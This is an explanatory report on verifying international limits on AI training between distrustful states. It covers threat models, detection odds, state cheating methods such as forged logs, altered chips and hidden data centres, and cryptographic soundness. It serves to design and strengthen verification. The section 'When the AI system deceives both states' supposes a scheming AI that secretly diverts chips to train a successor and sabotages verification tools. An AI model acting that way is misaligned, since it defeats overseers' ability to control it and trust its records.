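# Verification between distrustful states: threat models and standards of proof

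## What verification between distrustful states means

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines it as gathering and analysing information, then judging compliance. Most of the practice comes from arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed staff at each other's missile factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts their material to weapons. Since about 2023, a fairly small group of researchers has been asking whether something similar could work for artificial intelligence, particularly for limits on training, the long computation that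 turns data into a working model.

Two rival states may both prefer a world in which both hold back, yet neither will hold back alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, liken this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting. If verification lets each state see that the other is complying, the two may be able to reach a deal they otherwise could not.

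The hard part of verification is seeing whether the other state is complying. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) compares a parent checking that a child has brushed its teeth with a government checking a nuclear-armed rival. The parent can see the facts without special tools, while the government's information may be incomplete, secret and deliberately obscured. Harack puts AI agreements near the harder end of this range. A rival state can forge records, build its own hardware and order its citizens to lie. Even an honest state has reasons to limit inspectors' access, since anyone who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see military or commercial secrets.

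In terms borrowed from computer security, the *prover* is the state whose compliance is in question, together with the companies and people it can direct, and the *verifier* is the state or international body that checks compliance. Counting companies as part of the prover matters for AI because private firms own many of the machines, and a government that wanted to cheat could instruct them to help. In an agreement between two states, each is the prover on its own territory and the verifier on the other's. This moderates what either will ask for because, as UNIDIR and VERTIC note, a state that wants intrusive verification of its rival must usually accept equally intrusive verification itself.

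### From declaration to response

The sequence starts with a *declaration*, the prover's own statement of what it owns or did. Arms control declarations typically list the number, location and status of the weapons that a treaty limits. For AI, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that organisations declare their large collections of chips and what they use them for. The declaration of use is much more sensitive because it would include training data, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the paper proposes passing it through technology that lets the verifier test the material without reading it.

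A declaration gives the verifier something definite to test, though it proves nothing by itself. It also makes concealment a breach. If the rule requires a state to list every large data centre, failing to list one is a violation whatever goes on inside it.

The verifier then checks the declaration, which can contain false statements or leave something out. Omissions are usually harder to find because the verifier has to search for things the prover never mentioned. Baker and colleagues divide the problem further, into four places where the prover can hide a violation.

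After the checking, someone has to judge whether a state has complied. *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a report by a United Nations panel of government experts, accepts that international bodies may verify compliance but leaves the final assessment to states. Nobody in this field expects certainty. The IAEA says that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for "credible assurances" instead. How much certainty should satisfy a government is disputed.

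The last step is responding to a breach. If the breach comes from ignorance or a misreading of the rules, the United Nations panel recommends advice and help. For a deliberate breach, it lists stronger measures, from demands for clarification up to action by the Security Council. Baker and colleagues add measures that rivals would probably try first in an AI agreement, such as sanctions, export controls, or dropping their own compliance. They also consider a prover that refuses access. In nuclear practice, the verifier may presume that such a refusal points to a real violation, and a treaty can make the refusal itself an offence.

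The steps before the response must also be finished early enough for the response to work. Evidence that arrives after the cheater has gained the advantage may still be useful, but much less so. UNIDIR and VERTIC therefore ask whether a system has a reasonable chance of catching a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to act. A *significant violation* is the smallest breach that would matter to the other side's security, and so the smallest the system must catch. The *detection probability* is the chance of catching it within a stated time.

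### Where the evidence comes from

*National technical means* are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses without the other side's help. UNIDIR and VERTIC acknowledge that the phrase is partly a euphemism, since it covers anything the intelligence services can find out by any method. These means can reveal the general outline of a rival's AI activity, such as a new data centre or its power supply. They do not reliably show what the chips inside are computing, and Harack and colleagues judge them to be of limited use for this purpose. They are mainly valuable because they make it risky for a state to leave a whole site out of its declaration.

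MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, describes on-site inspections in which inspectors count chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras. These inspections could start almost immediately with current technology, provided the host state lets the inspectors in. Treaties normally restrict the equipment inspectors may carry, the areas they may enter and how long they may stay; UNIDIR and VERTIC remark that the ideal of inspection "anytime anywhere" is rarely achieved or even desirable. Inspectors also see a data centre only as it is on the day they visit, and chips that spent the last month training a forbidden model look much the same as chips that spent it answering customers' questions.

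To check what happened last month, the verifier needs technical records, such as logs of what each chip ran, power meter readings, and traces of the traffic between machines. MIRI suggests re-running a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Records are the only one of these sources that routinely shows both past activity and the computation itself. They are also the easiest to fake, because the prover's own equipment usually produces them. Much of the technical research on AI verification aims to create records that the prover cannot alter without leaving evidence.

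(Human testimony cuts across all this. Inspectors can interview staff, a whistleblower can come forward, and an intelligence service can recruit an engineer. Baker and colleagues treat each of these as a separate layer of verification.)

Sources of evidence are more useful when the verifier can compare them. Suppose the logs cover 8,000 chips in a hall where inspectors counted 10,000, or the power station supplies the site with far more electricity than the logged work would use. Neither discrepancy proves a violation, and either may have an ordinary explanation, but a cheater has to keep several accounts consistent with one another when the verifier holds some of the evidence.

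### Two ways of being wrong

A verifier can make two kinds of mistakes. It can conclude that a violating prover complies (a *false accept*), or its checks can flag a compliant prover (a *false alarm*).

UNIDIR gives ticket checks on trains as an everyday example of verification among people who broadly trust each other. The example also illustrates verification errors. If a few passengers carry forged paper season tickets with slightly wrong ink, an inspector cannot always tell these from genuine tickets that have faded and creased in people's pockets. The inspector will therefore miss some forgeries and question some honest passengers.

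The inspection has *soundness* if a passenger with a forged ticket gets through only with a small, stated probability. It has *completeness* if a passenger who paid gets through with high probability. The word "stated" is important here. "We hardly ever miss one" is no claim about soundness, whereas "we miss at most one forgery in twenty" is. (Cryptographers use both words in a stricter sense.)

Now let the inspector choose how strict to be. With invented numbers:

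| Rule | Forgeries that get through | Genuine tickets stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop any ticket with one flaw | 5 in 100 | 10 in 100 |
| Stop only tickets with two flaws | 40 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The evidence is the same in both rows, but the threshold has moved, making one error less common and the other more common. This happens whenever honest and dishonest cases look partly alike. In the IAEA's statistical terms, the two distributions overlap, and the power of a test (its chance of catching a real discrepancy) depends on how much they overlap. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, such as a scanner that reads a code in the ticket, or a second independent check. Better evidence takes money and time, and between states it also reduces secrecy, because getting it generally requires a closer look.

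In a two-state deal, a government that insists on the strict rule to keep its rival from cheating undetected must also meet that rule, so it will face more false alarms about its own honest conduct.

### Why the usual thing to count is chips

Ideally, a rule would define dangerous AI and ban it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the longer report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart behind MIRI's summary, explains that nobody has written such a rule because people do not yet understand the dangers well enough to specify them. Scher and Thiergart settle for a proxy, checking that AI chips are not doing large training runs. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy the data and algorithms that training also needs and hide them in a very small space. Electricity is easier to see than data or algorithms, but it has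 so many other uses that Baker and colleagues think accounting for it would be more intrusive than accounting for chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that a state can measure computing power and physically withhold it, and that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. There are therefore few places where new chips can enter the supply unnoticed.

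MIRI calls training computation a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. As algorithms improve, it takes less computation to train a model of a given ability, so each year more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Harack and colleagues also point out that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so the line between the two is unclear. Counting chips makes most sense for the largest projects, which use thousands of chips for months.

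### A two-state limit on undeclared training

In a hypothetical agreement that illustrates these ideas, two rival states each declare one million AI chips. Each chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and it is useful if it advances the work. A chip's advertised peak speed is higher than this useful rate. The agreement requires each state to declare any training run above 10²⁵ operations. These numbers come from no treaty and are chosen mainly to make the arithmetic easy.

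Suppose one state secretly puts 10,000 of its chips on a run of that size. Together they do

10,000 × 4×10¹⁴ = 4×10¹⁸ operations a second,

and the run therefore takes

10²⁵ ÷ 4×10¹⁸ = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Ten thousand chips are 1 per cent of the declared million, so the hidden run uses 1 per cent of the state's declared chip time over those 29 days. The cheater can also trade chips against time:

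| Chips on the hidden run | Time needed | Share of declared chip time in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 1% |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 100% |

The bottom row is more a limit than a practical plan, since real training loses efficiency when it is spread over so many machines. But the table shows the tradeoff a cheater faces. A small, slow run uses a small share of capacity but gives inspectors most of a year to come across it. A big, fast run is easier to notice while it is under way but may finish before inspectors arrive, and they can then detect it only from the records.

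In this agreement, the significant violation is one undeclared run of just over 10²⁵ operations. A false accept means the verifier clears a state that has carried out such a run. A false alarm means it flags a state whose 10,000 chips were used for something like weather forecasting.

The rule is hard to check because it bans neither the chips nor the training. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, and that this encouraged the INF negotiators to abolish a whole class of missile. Once the permitted number was zero, a single missile was proof of a breach. Under this rule, finding a chip doesn't prove a breach. The verifier has to establish what the chip was doing, among a million others that are mostly doing legal work. If its accounts of their use are only accurate to within 2 per cent, the whole 29-day run falls within the margin of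 error. Those accounts don't help if the 10,000 chips were never declared.

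## Stating the violation and the cheating state's options

The hidden run in the two-state example could use declared or undeclared chips, and a verifier that prepares for one case may miss the other. Security engineers handle this by writing a *threat model*, a description of who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. Without one, a detection rate of 90 per cent means little, because the same checks might catch a careless company nine times in ten and a government almost never. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries, and verification between rival states has to hold up against the last of these.

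### Writing the threat model

A threat model for a state prover starts with whatever claim the prover wants the verifier to accept. In the running example, it could read, "This year, nobody acting for this state carried out an undeclared training run above 10²⁵ operations." Negative claims like this are hard to check because they cover every chip the state could have used. Baker and colleagues note that a positive claim can take less work to check. If a company only wants to show that it trained a certain model on certain data, the verifier can examine that run without searching for hidden data centres. The phrase "acting for this state" matters because a state could rent chips in a third country that neither party inspects.

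Next comes the smallest significant violation, and here the existing proposals are far apart. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight of them. Four set a hard ceiling on training, somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. MIRI's proposed agreement, which Ruiloba Portilla (2026) describes in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and require states to declare runs above 10²². Koopmanschap and Barten also list a ceiling of 10²³ in the same agreement for post-training, the further training of an existing model. With the chips from the running example, a cheater who wanted to finish in 29 days would need:

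| Limit on a training run | Chips needed to reach it in 29 days |
|---|---|
| 10²² operations | 10 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10,000 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,000,000 |

Inspectors are unlikely to find ten chips, which would fit in a cupboard. An agreement can still require declarations at 10²², but its drafters should then state how much larger a violation must be for the verification system to catch it.

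The right number also changes over time, so the threat model needs to include a date. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take roughly 10²⁴ in two years.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from MIRI, targets a much smaller violation, in which a state secretly uses an approved AI model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya reasons that a system able to catch this would also catch secret training. An agreement may not need such a demanding standard. Cankaya asks readers what scale of evasion would matter, and whether defeating a slowdown would take one hidden run or several.

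Scher and Thiergart's threat model allows for a state that spends billions of dollars on evading verification and has physical access to the chips. Their top category of attacker, taken from earlier research on data-centre security, is an operation of about 1,000 people that lasts years and has a budget of up to $1 billion. The hidden run is cheap by comparison. Baker and colleagues quote a 2023 price of $30,000 for an H100, an Nvidia chip roughly as fast as those in the running example, so 10,000 of them would cost about $300 million.

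A state with that much money can also afford to work inefficiently. Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that a state would have to train models the way companies do, since companies choose their methods to save money. A company might prefer one site with 100,000 chips, but a state that wanted to hide the same project could spread it over 20 sites. Even if this cost 30 per cent more, the state could easily pay.

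For this reason they want verification to make a violation far harder, for example by making a prohibited run take over 100 times as long. The 29-day run would then take nearly eight years on 10,000 chips. A state that used 100,000 chips could still finish in about 290 days, but it would have to conceal a tenth of its declared capacity for most of a year, which would give inspectors a much better chance of detecting the violation.

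Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the cheating government colludes with all its domestic companies. Together they can build a replica of the verification equipment and rehearse attacks on it in private, so the verifier never sees the failed attempts. If a system stops nine out of ten attacks in trials, a state that has rehearsed will therefore use the one that gets through. Cankaya does think rehearsal has limits, since each attempt must still get past every layer of defence at once.

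Cankaya then sorts the contents of a data centre by how far the verifier can rely on them. Cameras or guards continuously watch who enters and which devices they touch. Inspectors check random samples of simpler things, such as non-digital components and tamper seals. The verifier should never trust some items, even after inspection, including any processor that its own side did not make. *If you can't trust then verify* reports that decades of arms control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would hide something in it.

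Cankaya treats the cheating state as a *covert adversary*, which cheats only if it expects not to get caught. The drafters of an agreement have to decide what "caught" means. A state might tolerate suspicion but fear proof, or it might need secrecy only until the hidden run ends, if it believes the finished model will be worth the sanctions.

The last part of the threat model lists what the cheater is assumed to be unable to do. In the running example, this might include making advanced chips in a secret factory, predicting which records the verifier will sample, breaking standard cryptography, and opening a sealed device without leaving marks. The last assumption allows for a state that can open the device but cannot hide having done so. Ansari argues that equipment should be tamper-evident, as in IAEA practice, and need not be tamper-proof.

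Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret chip factories infeasible for the next few years. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart are more worried about a world with highly capable AI. They suggest that a state's top operations might then use 100,000 AI systems as good as human experts, compared with about 1,000 people in today's largest. Such systems might find another way to make chips, or weaken cryptography that everyone now trusts. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can usefully design verification today to withstand superintelligent AI.

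### Four places to hide a violation

Once the verifier has described the cheater, it can ask where the violation might be. Baker and colleagues, adapting an IAEA framework, divide a state's large-scale AI computing into declared and undeclared work. Declared work can break the rules if the declaration is false or if it accurately describes something forbidden. Undeclared work can run on declared machines or on secret ones. If the verifier can rule out all four possibilities, it has ruled out a large violation.

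In the running example, the state makes a false declaration if it reports that 10,000 chips spent the month running weather forecasts when they were training a model. If it leaves those chips' work out of its reports, it makes undeclared use of a declared cluster. If it puts the chips in a building it never listed, or in an unlisted room of a data centre that inspectors already visit, it has an undeclared cluster.

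An honest but non-compliant declaration is hardly possible here, because the example's rule requires only a declaration, so a state that announces a run of 10²⁵ operations has complied. If the rule also required a safety test, the state might declare the run and hope that nobody noticed the missing test. Checking for this means examining what the model can do or what data went into it, which is a separate task from checking the logs. Technical proposals sometimes leave that task to others. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, explicitly does not address whether declared work is compliant.

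### Why the weakest check matters most

A cheater needs only one of these routes, and a rational one will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught. If the detection probabilities on the four routes are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, then

overall detection probability ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄).

Suppose the verifier would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time, a non-compliant one 90 per cent, undeclared use of a known cluster 85 per cent, and a hidden cluster 30 per cent. The average is 75 per cent, but the system's strength is about 30 per cent, because a cheating state can choose the hidden cluster. Spending heavily to raise detection of undeclared use from 85 to 99 per cent would not change that.

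Baker and colleagues add that the cheater may accept more risk for practical reasons. A hidden data centre takes time and money to build, so a state in a hurry might prefer to misuse machines it already has. Even so, the formula is useful as a reminder not to judge a system by its best part.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute* pointed out that Cankaya's scheme fails if a government and its companies can collude to build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. At a minimum, the reader wrote, both sides need chip tracking that they trust. Cankaya agreed and called the problem very important, but left it out of scope because its solutions seem more political than technical. That may be a sensible way to divide research, but it means that a detection probability for the monitored data centres doesn't apply to the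 whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that verification is likely to fail first at detecting hidden capacity. A site with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts and typically needs cooling towers or large chiller plants. These look odd on a small building, because only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In the one test the paper relies on, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

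Those results are for owners who were not trying to hide their sites. If a state is trying to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. The running example's 10,000 chips are therefore at the edge of what satellites can find, and the state could easily split them into two groups of 5,000. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 chips need about 6 megawatts, similar to the power used by 5,500 American homes, and think a state that had the chips could probably hide them.

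That condition gives the verifier a better chance to detect cheating, since it can try to trace the chips after they leave the factory. New chips are fairly easy to trace, but those already sold are harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after more work. In the running example, the verifier would need to estimate the state's total stock to within 1 per cent, since an error of that size could account for all 10,000 chips.

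### How small violations add up

The minimum formula assumes that the cheater commits the whole violation in one place. The cheater could instead do half the run on 5,000 declared chips, leaving that work out of its reports, and the other half on 5,000 chips in a hidden building. Each half is 5×10²⁴ operations, so both may go undetected if the verifier designed every check to catch runs of 10²⁵.

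This only helps a cheater who can train one model across separate sites, which slow connections between the sites normally make difficult. Scher and Thiergart expect such training to become practical, and note that Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres.

Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, in which each part of the verification system is set to detect violations half the size of the one that matters. Their framework splits in two twice, so the limit for each of the four routes is a quarter of the original. In the running example that is 2.5×10²⁴ operations, or 2,500 chips for 29 days. If the total on every route is below that figure, the sum must be below 10²⁵. But each check then has to detect a violation a quarter of the size, and ordinary errors in the data will more often look like cheating.

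Splitting the run doesn't always help the cheater, however. If each half has a 20 per cent chance of discovery and the two chances are independent, the verifier will find at least one half 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a single hidden site. Splitting does lower the risk if discovery gets much less likely as sites get smaller, as the satellite test suggests it does.

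### Cheating strategies and the evidence they leave

The four routes describe where a violation is. The methods of concealing it are separate, and a state would probably combine several.

*Altered hardware* means chips or monitoring devices that do something other than what their agreed design allows, such as under-reporting their own work. A state could tamper with a device after manufacture, which may break seals, or alter it at the factory, which involves other people. Someone with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that altering an existing design normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. Inspectors can also scan a sample of devices and compare them with the design, but this won't catch everything. The discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute* mentions an alteration that would be nearly impossible to detect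 even with an electron microscope, though one reader thought that analysing the chip's output would expose it.

*Forged logs* take fewer resources, but they have to be consistent with everything else the verifier can measure. If the state attributes the hidden run to weather forecasting, inspectors who repeat a sample of the supposed forecasts may get different results. Baker and colleagues describe other signs, such as declared work that seems to take longer than necessary or chips that draw too much power for that work. They also warn that a prover might fabricate results that pass a simple re-run, so the verifier would need extra tests to catch them.

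When the logs come from the verifier's own monitors, the state cannot just switch the monitors off, because the missing records would expose the cheating. As Cankaya points out, the state would have to make the monitors produce a convincing false record.

A subtler strategy is to *corrupt the reference measurements*. To judge whether the logs are plausible, the verifier must know how much time and power a job should take, which it may learn by running the job on the same type of chip. If the prover's side made the chip, it could have built in a hidden function that makes jobs appear to need more time and power than they do. In the running example, exaggerating by about 1 per cent would be enough to cover the whole hidden run. Baker and colleagues propose running the prover's code on hardware that the verifier made, and comparing the measurements with a theoretical model of the chip. The verifier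 could also imitate the chip in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the real chip, so it would only work for tiny samples.

Hidden sites can be discovered through the people and firms that supply them, as well as through their power and cooling. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to do this, so the state would have to share the secret with one of them.

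Finally, the state can *compel its staff* to lie. This takes few resources and supports every other strategy. Any evidence would come from contradictory interviews, leaks and intelligence sources. A careful state would involve few people, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

| Strategy | What the state does in the running example | Route it serves | Evidence it may leave |
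|---|---|---|---|
| Altered hardware | 10,000 declared chips train a model while reporting that they are idle | Undeclared use of declared clusters | Broken seals; scans that don't match the design; factory approval records |
| Forged logs | Records show 29 days of weather forecasting | False declaration | Results that inspectors cannot reproduce; too much power for the declared work |
| Corrupted reference measurements | Every declared job appears to need about 1% more chip time than it does | Undeclared use of declared clusters | Different results on the verifier's own hardware |
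| Hidden site | 10,000 chips run in one unlisted building, or 5,000 in each of two | Undeclared clusters | About 10 megawatts of power and cooling, or 6 at each smaller site; gaps in chip sales records |
| Compelled staff | Engineers tell inspectors that it was a normal month | Any of them | Contradictory interviews; leaks |

Several of these strategies depend on one another, which helps the verifier. For instance, a state that forges logs also needs engineers who will vouch for them, so a single interview may expose a forgery that passed every technical check. The evidence also varies in strength. A scan that doesn't match the agreed design is hard to explain away, whereas a building's high electricity use is only a reason to look more closely.

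### When the AI system deceives both states

Another reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute* objected that both parties in Cankaya's threat model are human coalitions, which leaves out an honest state whose AI system is scheming, meaning that it pursues its own aims while appearing to obey. Such a system could work entirely through permitted channels. Its records would pass the checks because they would accurately describe the computation, even though the computation served a harmful purpose.

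An AI system might also break the rule itself. If the state in the running example lets an AI system schedule the work on its million chips, the system could divert 1 per cent of them to train a successor. The government would then sign a false declaration in good faith. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) separates developers' checks on systems they fully control from outsiders' checks on systems someone else operates. In this case, the government wrongly believes it is in full control.

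A simple power meter that the AI system cannot reach could still reveal the run, because ten thousand busy chips draw the same power whoever set them to work. Interviews would be useless, since no employee would know about the run. The threat of punishment might also be useless, since the same reader doubted that deterrence applies to a system that may not care what happens after it gets caught.

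The verifier's own tools could also be affected. Cankaya's design uses AI agents to inspect records, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned AI system (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) might sabotage verification. Both governments could then be falsely reassured even though neither had lied. A threat model that covered this risk would list the AI systems as separate possible adversaries and state which meters, records and inspection tools they could alter.

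## What cryptographic soundness does and does not promise

In cryptography, soundness is a mathematical limit on how often any cheater can succeed by any method. This is stronger than the ticket inspector's error rates, which were estimates that a better forger could quickly make out of date. Soundness is attractive when the cheater is a state that can rehearse its attacks in private, as Cankaya assumes, because the limit also covers attacks the verifier has never thought of. But it applies only to a precisely worded statement under precisely worded conditions, so a government can easily take comfort from a proof of something other than what it wanted to know.

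### Interactive proofs

The formal definition goes back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), which compares a proof written in a book with one explained in class. A written proof has to cover every possible question in advance, while a lecturer can respond to the questions people ask. An *interactive proof* works like the lecture. The prover tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier chooses its questions partly by tossing coins.

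Let L be the set of true statements of some type, x a particular statement, and n the length of x. A prover P and a verifier V form an interactive proof system for L if, for every number k and every sufficiently long x:

- *Completeness*: if x is in L, V accepts with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵏ when it exchanges messages with P.
- *Soundness*: if x is not in L, V accepts with probability at most 1/nᵏ, whichever prover it exchanges messages with.

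The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the verifier must finish in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. "For every k" means that both errors must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power. People who build these systems usually just quote the *soundness error*, which is the highest probability that any cheater can get a false statement accepted, and the *completeness error*, which is the chance that an honest prover fails.

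For rival states, the important part of the guarantee is that it holds for any prover. The probabilities depend only on the verifier's coin tosses, so, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the verifier needn't trust the machine at the other end or even know what it is. But the verifier must trust its own coins. A state that could predict them, perhaps by tampering with the verifier's random number generator, could prepare the right answers every time.

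One of the paper's examples concerns square numbers, and a small version of it uses remainders after division by 7. The square of a whole number that isn't a multiple of 7 always leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4. Suppose the prover claims, truthfully, that 3 never appears. The verifier privately picks such a number at random, squares it and tosses a coin. On heads it sends the remainder of the square, and on tails it first multiplies the square by 3, so the remainder is always 3, 5 or 6. A prover who can recognise squares will therefore name the coin toss correctly every time.

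Now suppose the prover falsely claims that 2 never appears. Multiplying by 2 turns 1, 2 and 4 into 2, 4 and 1, so the heads messages look exactly like the tails messages and the prover can only guess. Its chance of being right is 1/2. (In a real protocol the divisor has hundreds of digits, and the verifier has no practical way to recognise squares by itself.)

A soundness error of 1/2 is useless for a treaty, but the verifier can repeat the test with fresh coins and accept only if the prover gets every answer right. After 40 rounds the error is

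(1/2)⁴⁰ = 1/1,099,511,627,776 ≈ 10⁻¹².

The ticket inspector could stop more forgeries only by also stopping more honest passengers. In this test, an honest prover names every coin correctly, so extra rounds take more time but never make it fail. Real equipment, however, makes errors. If an honest state's machine gave a wrong answer once in 1,000 rounds, it would fail a 40-round test about 4 per cent of the time.

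Repetition also reduces only the error from lucky guesses. If a bug in the verifier's software makes it accept wrong answers, it will accept them in all 40 rounds.

### Proofs, arguments and knowledge

In the strict sense, a *proof* is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, whereas an *argument* is sound only against one with limited computing power, because it relies on some problem being too hard to solve. Nearly all the systems proposed for AI are arguments, although people call them proofs. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say explicitly that their design for checking training runs is an argument.

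The hard problem usually concerns a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that ties the prover to a file without revealing it. A hash function computes the fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find two different files with the same one. A prover with unlimited computing power could find such a pair, commit to one file and later produce the other. No state has that much power, but one might have secretly found a weakness in the hash function. That state could then get false statements accepted whenever it liked, while the published soundness error stayed the same. Some arguments also need a trusted setup, which adds another secret that someone could keep.

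Designers accept these conditions because an argument can be much shorter than the computation it covers. The usual kind is a zk-SNARK, a "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". *Zero-knowledge* means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, defines a zk-SNARK as a way for a prover to convince an auditor that it knows a secret *witness* for a public statement. The auditor neither sees the witness nor repeats the computation. For AI, the witness would typically include the model's weights.

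The word "knows" is needed because the existence of a witness can be trivial. A fingerprint might be 256 bits long, while a large model is trillions of bits, so an enormous number of possible files share any given fingerprint. A proof that *some* file matches would be nearly worthless, so the verifier wants proof that the prover has one.

*Knowledge soundness* means that a prover without a witness could hardly ever convince the verifier. It requires an algorithm, called an extractor, that could recover a witness from any prover able to convince the verifier, except with a small stated probability. The extractor is used only in the mathematical proof of this guarantee. The verifier doesn't run it, because that would reveal the secret witness.

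### Why private retries change the numbers

A soundness error of 10⁻¹² is small enough for almost any purpose if the verifier asks its questions live. The verifier sees each wrong guess, and a cheater should expect about a trillion of them before it succeeds.

Many systems remove the live exchange so that a prover can produce a proof once and anyone can check it later. The standard method, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, derives the verifier's questions from a hash of the prover's own messages. A cheating prover can then test privately whether an attempt would succeed, and discard it and try again if not. The average number of attempts needed is about one divided by the soundness error, and a state has the computing power to make many attempts.

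The Bitcoin network gives an idea of how many. Its computers compete by calculating hashes, and in 2025 they reached a combined rate of about 10²¹ a second. If each attempt at a false proof cost as little as one hash, a cheater working at that rate would need:

| Soundness error | Expected attempts | Time at 10²¹ attempts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴⁰ (about 10⁻¹²) | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 nanosecond |
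| 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 20 minutes |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 years |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 11 billion years |

This comparison is deliberately harsh, because a real attempt would usually take more computation than one hash, and Bitcoin machines can't do other work. But the state in the running example has a million AI chips that together do 4×10²⁰ useful operations a second. If an attempt took 1,000 operations, those chips would get through 2⁸⁰ attempts in about 35 days. Designers of non-interactive systems therefore aim for something like 2⁻¹²⁸, although 2⁻⁴⁰ would be ample in a live exchange.

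A verifier should therefore also ask which part of a system a quoted figure describes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would prove only a random sample of training steps, because proving all of them would take too much computation. If 1 per cent of the steps are false and the verifier samples 1,000, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3×10⁻⁵ (roughly one in 23,000). That is far larger than 2⁻¹²⁸, and stronger cryptography around each sampled step would not reduce it. The paper calls its system "detection-grade" for this reason.

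A one in 23,000 chance of escaping detection would be far too high if the prover could retry privately. To prevent this, the verifier chooses a random seed before training and publishes only a commitment to it. The prover then commits to its records as the run proceeds. Once those records are fixed, the verifier reveals the seed, which determines the steps to check. The prover gets one attempt, and if it can't produce the material for a sampled step, the verifier rejects the run rather than drawing another sample.

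A cheater who alters a single step has much better odds of escaping detection. With 1,000 samples from a run of a million steps, the verifier would find that step about 0.1 per cent of the time. This may not matter much for a limit on computation, since nobody can hide 10²⁵ operations in one step of an otherwise honest run. It would matter more for a rule about what goes into the training data.

### Covert adversaries and evidence that others can check

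The theory of covert adversaries accepts much larger errors than these. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced it in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), for protocols in which parties compute something together without revealing their private data. They required that the honest party detect an attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the *deterrence factor*, instead of requiring that cheating almost never succeed.

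To achieve this, one party commonly prepares ten sealed copies of a computation, and the other opens nine at random and uses the tenth. If one copy is rigged, it has a nine in ten chance of being opened, so ε = 0.9. The remaining one time in ten, the definition allows the cheater to succeed completely, whether by learning the other side's secrets or changing the result.

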